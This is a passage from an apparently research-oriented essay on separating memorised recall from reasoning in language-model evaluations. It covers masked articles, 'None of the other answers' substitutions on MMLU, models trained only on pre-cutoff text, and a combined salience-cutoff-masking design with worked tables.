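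Accuracy fell as the share of replaced facts in an article rose towards half, then partly recovered when the researchers replaced all of them. A half-changed article still triggers recall of the real story but contradicts it. Incomplete masking could therefore lower accuracy more than complete masking, especially for famous subjects.

All of MemoReason's articles are about well-known subjects. Repeating the test with articles about obscure subjects would show whether the loss grows with salience. If recall or familiarity causes the loss, it should be smaller for those articles.

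### Replacing the right answer

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct answer in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". That option is then correct, and a model can't choose it by recognising a familiar answer. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy. GPT-4o fell from 84% to 58%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and o3-mini from 89% to 65%.

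Recall can still help with the altered questions. If a question asks for the capital of Australia, a model that recalls Canberra can use that fact to rule out the listed options. The change only stops a model from recognising the answer among the options.

The altered questions may also be harder, since a model has to reject every other option instead of finding one that looks right. In one of several results that support this objection, GPT-3.5 scored 9% on the altered MMLU questions, when random guessing would give 25%. A model that simply could not recall the answer should do no worse than guessing, so GPT-3.5 must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn from ordinary exams that such an option is usually wrong.

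Accuracy also fell by an average of 50% on an unpublished set of university entrance questions. The models could not have memorized those questions from a public copy, so most of the drop on MMLU probably had a cause other than memorization. The 7-point difference between the two tests is consistent with contamination, but the tests also differ in subject and difficulty.

A salience study can reduce this problem by comparing the drop in accuracy on famous items with the drop on obscure ones, instead of averaging over all items. If an alteration lowers accuracy by 20 points in both groups, the gap between them stays the same. This comparison fails if accuracy in one group is already near 100% or chance. Researchers could also test people on both versions to see whether the altered famous questions are harder for reasons unrelated to a model's training.

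### Models trained only on old text

Training a model only on text from before a given date prevents it from recalling later outcomes. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of small models trained this way. Trading on news with these models earned about as much, adjusted for risk, as trading with leading models, so knowledge of later events probably gave the leading models only a modest advantage.

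Dated models can also avoid a subtler problem, the mixing of meanings from different periods. "Running a program", for instance, meant organising an event in the early 1900s but now usually refers to computers. *NoLBERT* (2025) was trained only on text from 1976 to 1995 to try to avoid this.

Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date reduces its ability. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes that each new cutoff requires careful selection of text and another round of training. Old text is also scarcer. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces instruction-following models, including one trained only on text up to 1999, and acknowledges that they perform worse than current models. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model for each cutoff year on about 100 billion tokens.

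A weak model may not show the effect that researchers want to measure. *DatedGPT* compares forecasts from models trained before the year in question with forecasts from later versions that could have seen the outcomes. The extra information in the later version strongly predicted returns in one family of models with 4 billion parameters, but not in the ChronoGPT family, which did poorly overall. A model that memorizes little and reads headlines badly will show little recall, but that isn't evidence of how much a larger model recalls.

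Versions of the same model with different training cutoffs make a better comparison than unrelated commercial models, because their size and training method can be identical. The later version will still have more background knowledge.

Another option is to remove names from the training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on text with anonymized names scored 2.9% on closed-book questions, compared with 34.1% for a comparison model. On factual questions, its score rose from 43.1% to 48.1%, which the paper attributes to better use of context. A model can therefore lose most factual recall without getting worse at using the evidence in a prompt. Such a model would be a useful control in a salience study, although it would lack background knowledge as well as knowledge of outcomes.

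### Combining salience, cutoff and masking

Masking names and dates removes background knowledge as well as recall, and a difference in accuracy across the training cutoff may come from a change in difficulty rather than recall. Combining the two methods reduces some of these problems. For example, a researcher could ask a model about famous and obscure confidence votes from before and after its cutoff, once with names and dates and once without.

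This produces four gaps in accuracy between famous and obscure votes. The table shows what each gap would be, in percentage points, if a single cause produced a 20-point gap on named votes from before the cutoff. It assumes masking works perfectly and background knowledge doesn't go out of date.

| Cause of the gap | Before cutoff, named | Before cutoff, masked | After cutoff, named | After cutoff, masked | Estimate of recall |
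|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of outcomes | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Reasoning with background knowledge | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Easier reasoning on famous votes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The estimate is how much masking narrows the gap before the cutoff, minus how much it narrows the gap after the cutoff.

Real results would mix these causes. Suppose the gap before the cutoff is 22 points for named votes and 8 for masked votes, and the gap after the cutoff is 11 for named votes and 5 for masked votes. Before the cutoff, the named gap is 14 points larger than the masked gap, but this difference includes the benefit of background knowledge. The named gap is also 11 points larger before the cutoff than after it, but this difference includes a change in difficulty. The combined estimate subtracts the named-masked difference after the cutoff from the one before it, which gives (22 − 8)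 − (11 − 5), or 8 points.

The estimate will be too low if the model identifies famous votes despite the mask, because the masked results will still include some recall. It will be too high if the model's background knowledge of famous countries goes out of date faster, because masking then removes less of an advantage after the cutoff. The effect of losing information through masking cancels out only if it changes the gap equally before and after the cutoff. The researcher should test how often the model can identify masked votes in each group, and choose events close to the cutoff, but not rely on the last few months before it.

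Asking each question both with and without masking reduces the sample needed. But if masking changes whether the answer is correct for a fifth of the questions, a study would still need nearly 1,000 confidence votes in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 8 points. There may not be that many suitable votes, but company news could provide enough cases.

Glasserman and Lin's data provide a rough version of this design, with company size as the measure of salience. The table shows the change in daily returns, in hundredths of a percentage point, when the model's input included the company's name.

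| Period | Larger companies | Smaller companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cutoff | −3.1 | −5.9 | 2.8 |
| After cutoff | −6.2 | 5.2 | −11.4 |

The combined estimate is about 14 hundredths of a point per day (2.8 + 11.4). This suggests that recall may have helped with larger companies before the cutoff, even though names lowered returns overall. If the four differences are independent, the standard error is about 6.5, so the estimate is statistically significant. But the same calculation with the paper's regression coefficients gives an effect about half as large, which is not significant. The two groups also came from different news sources, so something other than company size could explain the result. A better test would use a single source and sort companies by the number of articles about them.
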